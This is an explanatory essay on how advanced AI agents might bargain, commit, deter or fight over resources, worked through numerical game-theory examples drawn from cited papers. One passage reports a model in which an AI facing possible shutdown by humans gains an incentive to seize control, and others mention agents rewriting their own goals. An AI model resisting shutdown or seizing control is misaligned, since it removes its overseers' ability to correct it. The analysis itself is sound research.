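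More intelligence may not help agents agree. An agent that studies its rival may discover that the rival has made a commitment, which it then has to respect. It can avoid this by committing before it learns about the rival. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit while it still knows little, even though they would do better as a group if they all learned more first. As a result, a very intelligent system may make its most important commitments before it has thought them through. It can also make commitments that a person can't, by altering its code. Kokotajlo contrasts this with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

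One objection to the worry about commitment races is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that people worry about their reputations, and that this may restrain AI systems less if the stakes are high enough or there are few other powerful agents to impress. People also do fight costly wars, especially when there is no authority over them. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but he isn't certain.

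*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argued that a superintelligent system could avoid another agent's influence by not simulating that agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. If neither agent simulates the other before committing, they may make the incompatible demands that cause the problem.

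Agents that can inspect each other's code could find it easier or harder to agree. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that this lets them verify cooperative commitments, but also makes aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents may make incompatible demands even if neither is trying to take advantage of the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

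The difference between these rules can be large. Suppose a region has 100 star systems, A can use at most 50 of them, and a war would leave both agents with nothing. Nash's solution gives each agent 50, because that division maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 33 and B about 67, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If A insists on Nash's solution and B insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands add up to about 117 star systems.

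The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why an agent might refuse an unfair offer even when it knows war will follow. An agent known to accept anything slightly better than war would invite others to offer it no more than that. A system might learn to refuse such offers in training or by imitating people. Systems that train together would probably learn compatible ideas of fairness, since failed deals would lower their rewards, but independently developed systems may not. Stastny and colleagues (2021) call this problem normative disagreement.

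Human bargaining provides a rough comparison. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Center on Long-Term Risk cites a study in which average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less with members of other cultures, though distrust of strangers could explain this equally well.

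Agents that try to agree on a rule first could fail for the same reasons, because each rule favours one of them and they would have to bargain over which to use. Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". It accepts that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to work out a rule together, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems. Human developers might find it easier to agree in advance, because they don't yet know which rule would favour their own system.

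People often reach agreement with the help of a *focal point*, a solution that stands out to both sides, such as a river that serves as a border. Goldstein thinks AI systems and humans may lack focal points. Two states can agree to spare each other's cities, but an AI system may have no cities or civilians, so such a deal would not be mutual. He suggests creating more similarities, for instance by granting AI systems physical territory. Two AI agents would have more in common. For example, both might depend on data centres and power plants, and they could agree not to attack each other's.

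### Making a failed negotiation less costly

Agents that can't agree on a fair division may still agree that a breakdown shouldn't lead to a real war. This is the idea behind *safe Pareto improvements*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they can accept it without predicting the result of their negotiations or agreeing on what is fair.

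*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. A country without an army would lose badly to one with an army, so by default both commissions raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

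The countries can improve on this by ordering their commissions not to raise armies. They also order the commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| Choices | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions must value it | Without armies, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
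| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that whenever they would have gone to war, they now make two unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The instructions must also be visible and binding, and each must apply only if the other country gives a matching one. Otherwise Aliceland could secretly keep its army and take the desert. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on promises whose breach others can detect afterwards, such as a promise to disarm.

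AI agents could use the same idea by simulating a war. Suppose A demands 70 and B demands 50, but both have promised to give the region to the winner of a simulated fight if their demands clash. A then expects 60 from the simulation instead of 50 from a war, and B expects 40 instead of 30. This works even if A puts its chance of winning at 0.85 and B puts A's chance at 0.6. A would then expect 85 from the simulation and 75 from a war, while B would still expect 40 and 30. No fixed division could give both agents as much as they expect from a war. Both have to trust the simulation, though, and an agent may be reluctant to reveal a secret weapon to make it accurate.

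Another version is a *surrogate goal*. An agent builds a successor that cares about some new, harmless thing slightly more than about the agent's original goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then has reason to threaten that thing instead. If they carry out the threat, they don't damage the original goal.

However, making a breakdown less harmful can make agents more stubborn. Without the simulation, B would get 30 whether it gave in to A's demand for 70 or fought. With the simulation, B expects 40 if it refuses, so A can no longer get 70 by committing first and may prefer not to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more.

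In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when agents would choose to take part. In their model, computer programs that can read each other's code bargain for their owners. Each program has a default demand and a set of fallback outcomes it would accept if the defaults clash. If the two sets overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they stick to their defaults.

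DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. If the assistants can renegotiate, they can at least fall back on the third slot. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent will be willing to use programs that guarantee it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In this example, the guaranteed payoff is 1.

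This guarantee may not help A and B much. If every division that gives A between 50 and 70 is possible, the lowest payoffs are 50 for A and 30 for B, the same as from fighting. The guarantee is valuable when war is much worse than giving in completely, as it probably would be if both sides had extremely destructive weapons.

The proof also assumes that agents commit independently of each other and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Each must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, now lists these assumptions as open problems. It also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default,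 but worries that the systems or their developers might first make hasty commitments that rule these improvements out.

Agents may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several kinds on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made improvements available much more often, but it also tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

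Another proposal is to sell the risk of a breakdown to an outsider. Suppose two players would lose 9 each if both refused to give way, while every other outcome is worth 6 to them in total. They promise that if both refuse, they will choose an outcome worth 6 instead of clashing and pay the outsider 24. Each still ends up with −9, so neither has a new reason to be stubborn. If each refuses with probability 1/6, the outsider should be willing to pay up to 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, for this contract, and the players split the price. The scheme needs an outsider who has their own resources and can't influence the game, so two agents that control everything between them would have nobody to sell the contract to.

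## How long can a temporary agreement last when power is shifting?

Agents that know each other's strength exactly and have made no rash commitments can still fight if their relative strength is changing. Suppose A is growing faster than B. Both might like a deal in which B doesn't attack now and A treats B generously later. But by then A will be able to take more, and nothing will stop it. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know the stronger side's guarantee will be worthless once it dominates, so the weaker side may attack first. Political scientists call this a preventive war.

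Powell doubts that ignorance about the opponent explains most long wars. He cites Fearon's count that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, even though after a few years of fighting each side usually understands the other's capabilities and resolve. He also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after growing more certain of Hitler's aims.

### Fighting before the balance changes

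Suppose the region yields 100 in each of four periods, and neither agent discounts the future. If they fight, each agent takes a one-time loss of 10, and the winner keeps the region for good. A's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.9 afterwards.

If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150. If it waits and fights in the second period, it expects only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20. So even if A gives B all of the first period's yield, B expects only 120 in total from waiting.

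A could also promise B a larger share of the later yield, but B would not believe a promise of more than 40. From the second period on, A can expect 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 from a fight, so it will not accept less than that. A's best credible offer is therefore worth 140 to B, and B attacks because it expects 150 from war. Both agents would prefer a deal that gives A 240 and B 160, since war gives A only 230. But that deal would require A to hand over at least 60 after it had become strong, when it could threaten to fight and give up only 40.

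If only two periods follow the first, fighting now is worth 110 to B, the same as taking the first period's yield and fighting later. B is therefore indifferent between the two even if A concedes nothing more. A can credibly offer up to 130 in total, so they can make a deal, but they can't if three or more periods follow the first.

Powell's general condition for war is that the rising side's fighting value grows from one period to the next by more than a fight would waste. With three later periods, A's fighting value rises by 30, from 230 to 260, and a fight wastes 20, so the condition is met. It is not met with two later periods, because A's fighting value stays at 170.

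The speed of the change also matters. If A's chance climbed to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9, A could compensate B over several periods while B could still credibly threaten to fight. War would then be unavoidable only if nine or more periods followed the first.

An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem even if neither agent is growing. In Powell's account, an agent that talks instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose two agents are making a one-time division of a region worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Striking first raises A's chance of winning from 60% to 75%, or B's from 40% to 55%. A then expects 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65 from a surprise attack, and B expects 0.55 × 100 − 10 = 45. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can give both agents as much as they expect from attacking first. AI agents that could disable each other with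 a sudden cyberattack might face this problem.

Even when the balance of power is stable, agents may choose war to avoid arming indefinitely. Suppose the two equal agents from the earlier arms race face the same choice every period, and each spends 25 on arms and keeps 25. A decisive war would give each an even chance of winning the whole region and no longer needing to arm. If they are patient, both would prefer this to an armed peace unless the war permanently destroyed at least half the region's value. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

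All these calculations assume that a fight settles the dispute. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticize existing versions of the theory for not explaining how fighting resolves a commitment problem unless one side is wiped out. This gap is serious for AI agents because they might survive as back-ups elsewhere. If B destroyed 63/64 of A's industry but A could double what remained every month, A would recover fully in six months. B would then have to attack twice a year to keep A weak, which makes a preventive attack much less attractive.

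### When territory itself brings power

Instead of fighting, B might give A part of the region. But a power plant there would make A stronger, so A may soon demand more. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) asked whether such concessions must end in war. In his model, one side demands a division in each period, and the other accepts it or fights. Each side's odds of winning depend on how much territory it held in the previous period.

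Fearon found that two sides never fight if their odds of winning a war change smoothly with the territory they hold, the territory can be divided as finely as they like, and neither side likes gambling. The side making demands asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving in and fighting. The other side then loses territory gradually, a pattern known as "salami tactics".

How much the weaker agent loses depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a fight. Suppose an agent's strength grows with the square of its territory. If A holds 60 of the region's 100 units, it wins with probability 0.69, and with 80 units it wins with probability 0.94. Its chance of winning always exceeds its share, so it keeps demanding more. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 per period and a fight lowers each one's payoff by 10, A first demands only about 0.6 of a unit,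 but its demands grow with its territory. After about 22 periods it holds more than 90 units, and it takes the rest a few periods later.

If strength instead grows only with the square root of territory, A wins with probability 0.67 when it holds 80 units, which is less than its share. B can then credibly threaten to fight for more, and A gives territory back until the division is close to even. Fearon calls the first case offence dominance and the second defence dominance, but he is measuring how much strength territory brings, not how hard it is to attack.

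Small concessions don't always prevent war. In the first case, suppose the 100 units are identical data centres, so A can't ask for 0.6 of one. B would rather fight than give up a whole data centre, because more demands would follow, and A would rather fight than stay at 60.

A single concession, such as a mountain pass or the only launch site, can also cause a sudden jump in the odds of winning a war. War can then occur in Fearon's model, because the side that gives up the site can't rely on the other not to demand more. Powell adds that when war permanently destroys a fraction d of the region's value, war is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d). If d is 0.2, that is 25 percentage points. A smaller jump can still cause war if the side that wants more territory makes all the offers.

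### If A's industry doubles every month

Suppose each agent's chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined industry. A starts with 1.5 times as much industry as B, so its chance is 0.6. If A's industry doubles every month while B's stays the same, A's chance rises to 0.75 after one month, 0.86 after two and 0.92 after three. Suppose also that the region yields 100 a month and each agent loses 10 by fighting. B then attacks at once if the region will stay useful for seven months or more.

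If B's industry doubled every two months, A's lead would take two months to double instead of one. This slower shift wouldn't help much with a star, which lasts billions of years, because B could receive only a tiny part of the star's value before A became dominant. A fixed loss of 10 from war would also be trivial compared with the stakes. If war instead destroyed a fraction of everything the star would yield, a patient B facing certain defeat later would attack unless that fraction was at least 29 per cent.

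In Fearon's model, a concession gives B time to use its remaining territory before A's next demand. At one doubling a month, A needs only three or four days to expand its industry from 60 units of territory to 65. The shorter this time is, the smaller the concessions B will accept, and the more likely that even the smallest possible concession is too big. But territory may eventually limit growth. If both agents have filled their territory and strength is proportional to it, an agent with 60 per cent of the territory also has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and neither gains by fighting.

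### Designing a truce that lasts

A short renewable truce limits the damage if an agent has misjudged the deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests a first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. It cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. But renewal doesn't solve B's problem in the four-period example, which assumed A could demand better terms in every period.

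A truce with a known end date can collapse early. Suppose a truce limits the two equal agents to spending 5 each per period on arms. Each agent keeps 45 per period if both comply, about 60 if it alone cheats, and 25 if the arms race resumes. In the last period, neither has any reason to comply. Both therefore expect an arms race in the last period whatever they do in the second-to-last, so they have no reason to comply in that period either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

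If the end date is uncertain, the agents can keep the limit as long as each believes the truce has at least a 43 per cent chance of continuing to the next period. Real agents may not work backwards all the way from a known end date, but Forethought also expects them to race for a stronger position before renegotiation.

Agents could instead agree to grow at the same rate. If A and B both double every month, A's chance of winning stays at 0.6. Forethought says that such an agreement relies on the threat of retaliation to deter small violations, so each agent must be able to see the other's capabilities, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. Inspections would have to be frequent. If A secretly grew at twice the agreed rate, a monthly inspection would catch it only after its chance of winning had reached 0.75, while a weekly one would catch it at about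 0.64.

The rising agent can also give up some of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011, *Bargaining over power*) argues that a rising state could hand over some of its capabilities or abandon a weapons programme rather than let its rival attack. He extends the standard two-period model so that the two sides bargain over military resources as well as territory, and proves that in this model they never fight, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

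In the four-period example, A could give up enough capacity to limit its later chance of winning to 0.8. B would then get at least 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 50 after the first period. If B also received all of the first period's yield, it would have at least 150, the same as from fighting now. A would get up to 250, compared with 230 from war.

Chadefaux notes that states have often made such concessions. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles in 1987, for example, and India and Pakistan withdrew troops from their border in 2002. But France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and war broke out within days. He adds that talks over power can fail because one side values the future more than the other, or because of third parties, domestic politics, or capabilities that are hard to exchange. AI agents could hand over chips or power plants fairly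 easily, but proving that they had deleted every copy of some software would be much harder.

### Can a rising agent show that it will hold back?

A might never have intended to exploit B. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals of this if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning enough power to get its way on every issue and keep that position indefinitely. Their model has two states. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but state B doesn't. A chooses a costly signal, and B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate B. They compare four kinds of signal:

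| Signal | When A bears the cost | Can it prevent an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if A dominates B | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as A's gain |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever A does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | No |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but A recovers it by showing restraint | Yes, under the same condition |

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, and B would lose 100 if A dominated it. Dominating B would be worth 60 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained A. If A promises not to dominate B and would lose at least 60 by breaking that promise, even an aggressive A keeps it, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces.

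A can't show that it is restrained by making a sacrifice. If the sacrifice is 15, an aggressive A will make it too, because it avoids the war and later gains 60. The sacrifice would have to exceed 80 to put off an aggressive A, but a restrained A would not give up more than 20 to avoid a war that would leave it 20 worse off.

Tying hands can also reveal A's type, but only in the unusual case where an aggressive A would rather fight early than either break its promise later or leave its advantage unused. It might prefer an early war if it feared that B would catch up.

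It may be hard to find a penalty large enough to make a state keep its promise. Reputation matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. They suggest that the United States could keep computer chips in another country and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it broke its promise. But a loss that seems enormous today might be trivial to a state with powerful AI, which might also be able to take the chips back by force.

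A's intentions can also change. Patell and Guest calculate that B will attack if it thinks a restrained A has more than a 20 per cent chance of turning aggressive. That threshold is the cost of war divided by the cost of being dominated in this example, and it assumes that an aggressive A would dominate B. A penalty of 60 or more would still deter an A that turned aggressive later, as long as dominating B was worth no more than 60 to it.

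The model assumes that A will certainly gain the advantage. In reality, B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A will get it, or that A would use it. If B puts the chance of all three at 15 per cent, it expects to lose 15 by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it waits even without a signal. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is more feasible under realistic uncertainty, especially if it only has to last until the rival catches up.

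The basic result carries over to AI agents, because it depends only on payoffs and the order of moves. But many of the penalties for breaking a promise do not carry over. An agent may have no voters to answer to, and if only two agents matter, nobody else can punish it. A's intentions could change through retraining or rewriting its own goals instead of through an election. An agent might let its rival inspect its goals instead of signaling them indirectly, but the inspection would have to cover its successors too, because, as Patell and Guest point out, a system that can't be used for domination might still help build one that can.

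### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strongest

Agents could avoid some of these problems by making a deal before they know who will become stronger. Forethought compares such a deal to insurance, which people have to buy before their house burns down. In its example, one agent will have 100 units of resources and the other 25, and each is equally likely to be the one with more. Each agent's satisfaction is the square root of what it has. Without a deal, each expects a satisfaction of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to share equally, each is certain to have 62.5 units, which gives a satisfaction of about 7.9. After they learn the outcome, the luckier agent would have to give up 37.5 units and get nothing in return.

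Forethought also considers two powers competing for a decisive advantage, where the winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources and the odds are even, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of competing. That leaves 9,800 units to divide between them. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, this surplus falls to about 6,000, and at 99 per cent it is below 900.

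The two powers should expect the surplus to shrink if they wait. Their current estimate of the odds already reflects everything they expect to learn, so they should expect no change in it on average. But a move towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. The stronger side may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share of today's surplus to settle now.

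This argument depends on risk aversion. Two risk-neutral agents would gain nothing from the insurance and would save only the cost of fighting.

Early deals also have to last until someone wins. In the insurance example, the agent with 100 units has to hand over 37.5 when it no longer needs the other's help. This is the same commitment problem that led B to attack. Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether a deal between great powers could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

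Another objection is that agents might commit themselves before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold them for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. An agent whose goals are still changing could make a similar mistake. To limit the damage, the parties could commit only a small fraction of their future resources, such as 10 per cent, or let a later AI model cancel a deal that was unwise given what they knew at the time. But if deals could be cancelled, the agent that turned out to be stronger would have every reason to claim that the deal had been a mistake.

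Forethought favours allowing some early deals with safeguards. It considers resource-sharing between major powers the most promising kind, but also the hardest to arrange. The parties would have to sign while they were still uncertain who would win and while the technology for monitoring and enforcing the deal was largely untested.

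## When do mutual threats keep agents out of a shared region?

Two agents that can't trust each other to keep a deal may still stay out of a region because each threatens to punish the other for entering it. This is *deterrence*, which means keeping another agent from acting by threatening to harm it more than it would gain. Mutual deterrence here requires no treaty, but it leaves the region unused. The agents might accept that waste for a while if they can't agree on how to divide the region, or if they care about it mainly because either could use it to attack the other's home.

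B can deter A only if both of these conditions hold:

- the penalty that A expects is larger than A's gain from entering;
- the threat is credible, because B would rather carry it out than give way or can't stop its own response.

Suppose A would gain 100 by taking the whole region, and B threatens to destroy machines worth 200 to A elsewhere. A won't count the full 200, because B might fail to respond. B has to notice the seizure, work out who is responsible, and still have working weapons if A attacks them first. If B's chances of managing each step are 90, 80 and 70 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 200, or about 101, barely more than A's gain. If a better surprise attack lowers the last chance to 60 per cent, the expected penalty falls to about 86 and A enters.

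An agent has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate after a surprise attack. An AI agent with copies in many places might keep this capability more easily than a country with a few missile bases. But if all the copies run the same software, one flaw could disable them together. Agents may also find it harder than states do to identify who attacked them, since an unmarked machine could belong to anyone, and punishing the wrong agent would not deter the attacker.

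The second condition depends on what B would lose by carrying out its threat. Suppose that B loses the full value of any part of the region A takes, and that driving A out of whatever it has just taken would use resources worth 15 to B. If A seizes everything, B gives up 15 to avoid losing 100, so its threat is credible.

### Taking the region in small steps

A can get around this threat by taking 10 at a time. B would have to give up 15 to recover 10, so it lets the first seizure go, and then the second. After ten seizures A has the whole region, although B would have fought for it if A had taken it all at once. Schelling compared such tactics to those of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts wading, and no single step seems worth a confrontation.

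B might answer the first seizure to prevent the other nine. This fails if A knows exactly how much B would lose by answering or by giving way. B won't answer the tenth seizure, because there are no more to prevent and B would lose 15 by answering but only 10 by giving way. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth seizure and so on back to the first, as it did with the truce that had a known end date.

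Small steps stop working if B can recover several pieces at once. After two seizures B has lost 20, and it would have to give up only 15 to get all of it back. A therefore has to make each piece hard to retake before taking the next. Machines that build more machines might do that quickly.

B's home is easier to protect than the shared region. Suppose B's home is worth 1,000 to it, and losing a piece worth 10 raises the chance of losing the rest by 1 percentage point. B's expected loss from the seizure is then 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than it would lose by responding. So both agents can be safe at home while one gradually takes the whole shared region.

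### Making the threat believable

B could announce a clear line, for example that it will respond to any entry. This removes misunderstandings, but B would still have to give up 15 to recover 10. The line helps mainly because other agents can use B's first response, or failure to respond, to predict what B will do later.

That matters if A is unsure how much B would lose by answering, because B can then build a reputation. Suppose answering the first seizure has a probability r of making A give up the other nine. B loses 15 by answering, recovers 10, and expects to save another 90r, so answering is worthwhile if r is above about 6 per cent. Even slight doubt on A's part could therefore protect the whole region. But the transparency that would help the agents verify promises would also expose a bluff, so if A can inspect B's code, it may have no doubt left.

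B could instead build a system that retaliates against every intrusion and that B can't switch off. A will stay out if the penalty is large enough and A knows about the system before moving. But the system may also respond to false alarms. If it has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a war by mistake, the chance of at least one such war within a century is 63 per cent. For agents that plan over millions of years, even a yearly risk of one in a million is serious.

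Another method is to station forces in the region. Schelling's example was the Western garrison in Berlin. It was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but its soldiers' deaths would have made it very hard for Western governments to do nothing. If each seizure of territory worth 10 to B also destroys machines worth 10 to B, B loses 20 and will give up 15 to respond. This may work less well for AI agents, because a garrison of copies backed up elsewhere loses only its hardware. Moving machines into an empty region may also look like the start of a seizure.

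The most direct solution is a penalty in proportion to the offence. Suppose B still has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a small seizure and an 80 per cent chance of identifying A, and A leaves B's weapons alone. The expected penalty is then 0.72 times the actual one, so B needs a response that causes a loss of at least 14 for A and less than 10 for B. Weapons that can only destroy a whole planet can't produce such a response. Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that the threatener can show, by responding to the first few offences, that it will respond to the rest.

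### Attacking out of fear

Threats can also cause the attack they are meant to prevent. Suppose neither agent wants a war, but each would suffer badly if the other struck first. In this table, A's payoff comes first:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A attacks | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A waits too, because 50 is more than 40. If A is sure that B will attack, A attacks, because 20 is more than 0. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both agents wait and one where both attack. If A thinks B will attack with probability p, A's expected payoff is 40 − 20p from attacking and 50 − 50p from waiting, so A attacks if p is above one third.

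In the earlier case, each agent expected more from a surprise attack than from any fair division, but here an agent that attacks a peaceful rival loses 10. A might still attack because it thinks B is afraid of A, even if it doesn't think B is hostile. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds the same pair of equilibria in a game between human authorities and a single AI system, where the humans choose whether to trust the system or shut it down. It adds that the system might have more incentive to seize control if it expected an imminent attack.

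A secure second strike makes the peaceful equilibrium much safer. Suppose an agent that is attacked while waiting can retaliate, so that it gets 15 instead of 0 and the attacker gets 25 instead of 40. If A believes B will attack with probability p, attacking is worth 25 − 5p to A and waiting is worth 50 − 35p, so A now attacks only if p is above 83 per cent.

### When the agents don't know who else is there

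Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) popularized a more extreme version of this fear, in which a civilization that finds another should strike immediately because it can't be sure the other won't. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of this decision and found that ten assume each player knows who all the others are. Dam asks what happens if an agent can never be sure it has found everyone nearby.

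In the model, agent A has located agent B and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. A wants only to survive for as long as possible. The case for striking is strongest when A knows that B will attack in every later step. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step if nobody attacks, B's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, and A's strike destroys B 90 per cent of the time. If no other agent acts over three steps, A expects to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them by striking and 1.91 by doing neither, a gain of about 0.72 of a step.

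Suppose an unseen agent C destroys B by itself in the first step, then helps A if A held back and attacks A if A struck. Holding back is then better for A by almost 0.9 of a step. If A gives this possibility probability w, and otherwise expects nobody else to act, striking is better only if 0.72(1 − w) is more than 0.9w, which means w must be below about 0.445.

Dam proves that every choice A could make has such a threshold, and that it is always below one half if an unseen agent could be close enough to respond in the next step. Below the threshold, A's choice is best whatever else A believes about unseen agents, but above it at least one belief about them favours a different choice. The only exception is an agent that knows every other option would destroy it. In the example, the threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred.

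This doesn't show that striking first is a mistake, because the proof uses the version of C that is most awkward for A, and A may have good reason to think that unseen agents who would help it are rare. If there are none, the threshold over two hundred steps rises from 0.039 to 0.474. The threshold also depends on distance. Over six later steps, it is 0.768 if no response from an unseen agent can arrive before the fifth.

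Dam also finds that a strike can protect A by attracting a weak enemy. In the example, a strong hostile agent has one attack to make and would use it on A if A stayed quiet. If A strikes B, a weak hostile agent notices A and attacks first. The strong agent is then less likely to find A still there, so it attacks someone else. A can't harm either hostile agent, but it expects to be present at the start of 4.87 of seven steps after striking, compared with 1.97 after staying quiet.

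The model is a limited guide to territory because its agent values only survival. Its central assumption also fits some situations better than others. Two AI agents on Earth might be able to list everyone with enough computing power to matter, although hidden copies would make the list unreliable. Nobody could complete such a list among the stars, so A's knowledge of B would not be enough to justify either striking first or holding back.

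### Racing towards a shared disaster

Deterrence also relies on an agent being safer if it holds back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which this isn't true. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes the whole prize. If the winner's system is unsafe, both players suffer the same disaster.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying the system reduces the deployer's payoff by 10, there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is safe, and a disaster reduces each player's payoff by 100. The first to deploy has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −10. The other player gets none of the prize but still faces the disaster, so its expected payoff is −50. Each player would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even though it expects a loss either way.

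Making the disaster worse doesn't deter the players, because it lowers both their expected payoffs equally. If it costs each of them 1,000, the one who goes first expects −460 and the other expects −500, so going first is still better by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes, not territory, at which players race even though they expect to lose by it. This range runs from 20 to 120 in the example and from 20 to 1,020 with the larger disaster.

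Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a nuclear attack can expect to avoid nuclear war if its rival is also deterred, so its expected payoff from waiting is about zero. Attacking is then worthwhile only for a prize above 120, or above 1,020 with the larger disaster. A worse disaster therefore discourages an attack, but it has no effect in the race.

The contrast depends on the assumption that the loser of the race cannot strike back, because the winner's system dominates it completely. In the example, if the loser could still destroy 80 of the winner's 100, going first would be no better than going second. An AI agent with copies spread over many places may keep more power to retaliate than Tan assumes, but it would also have to be willing to use that power after losing.

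The comparison also omits the case where neither player deploys. Both would then get 0, which is better than −10, so a player that was sure its rival would wait should wait too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each player expects the other to continue. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, players choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint can be stable if the risk is large enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that can each race or pause, and calculates how high the costs must be for pausing to serve their own interests. Players in the suicide region therefore seem to attack largely out of fear, and the region might disappear if they could reassure each other in time.

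Inspections might provide that reassurance while both players are far from success. But Tan expects inspections to cause a rush near the end, because a player that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to hurry. If A thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and B's only 50 per cent, going first is worth an extra 10 to A when a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and an extra 100 when the loss would be 1,000.

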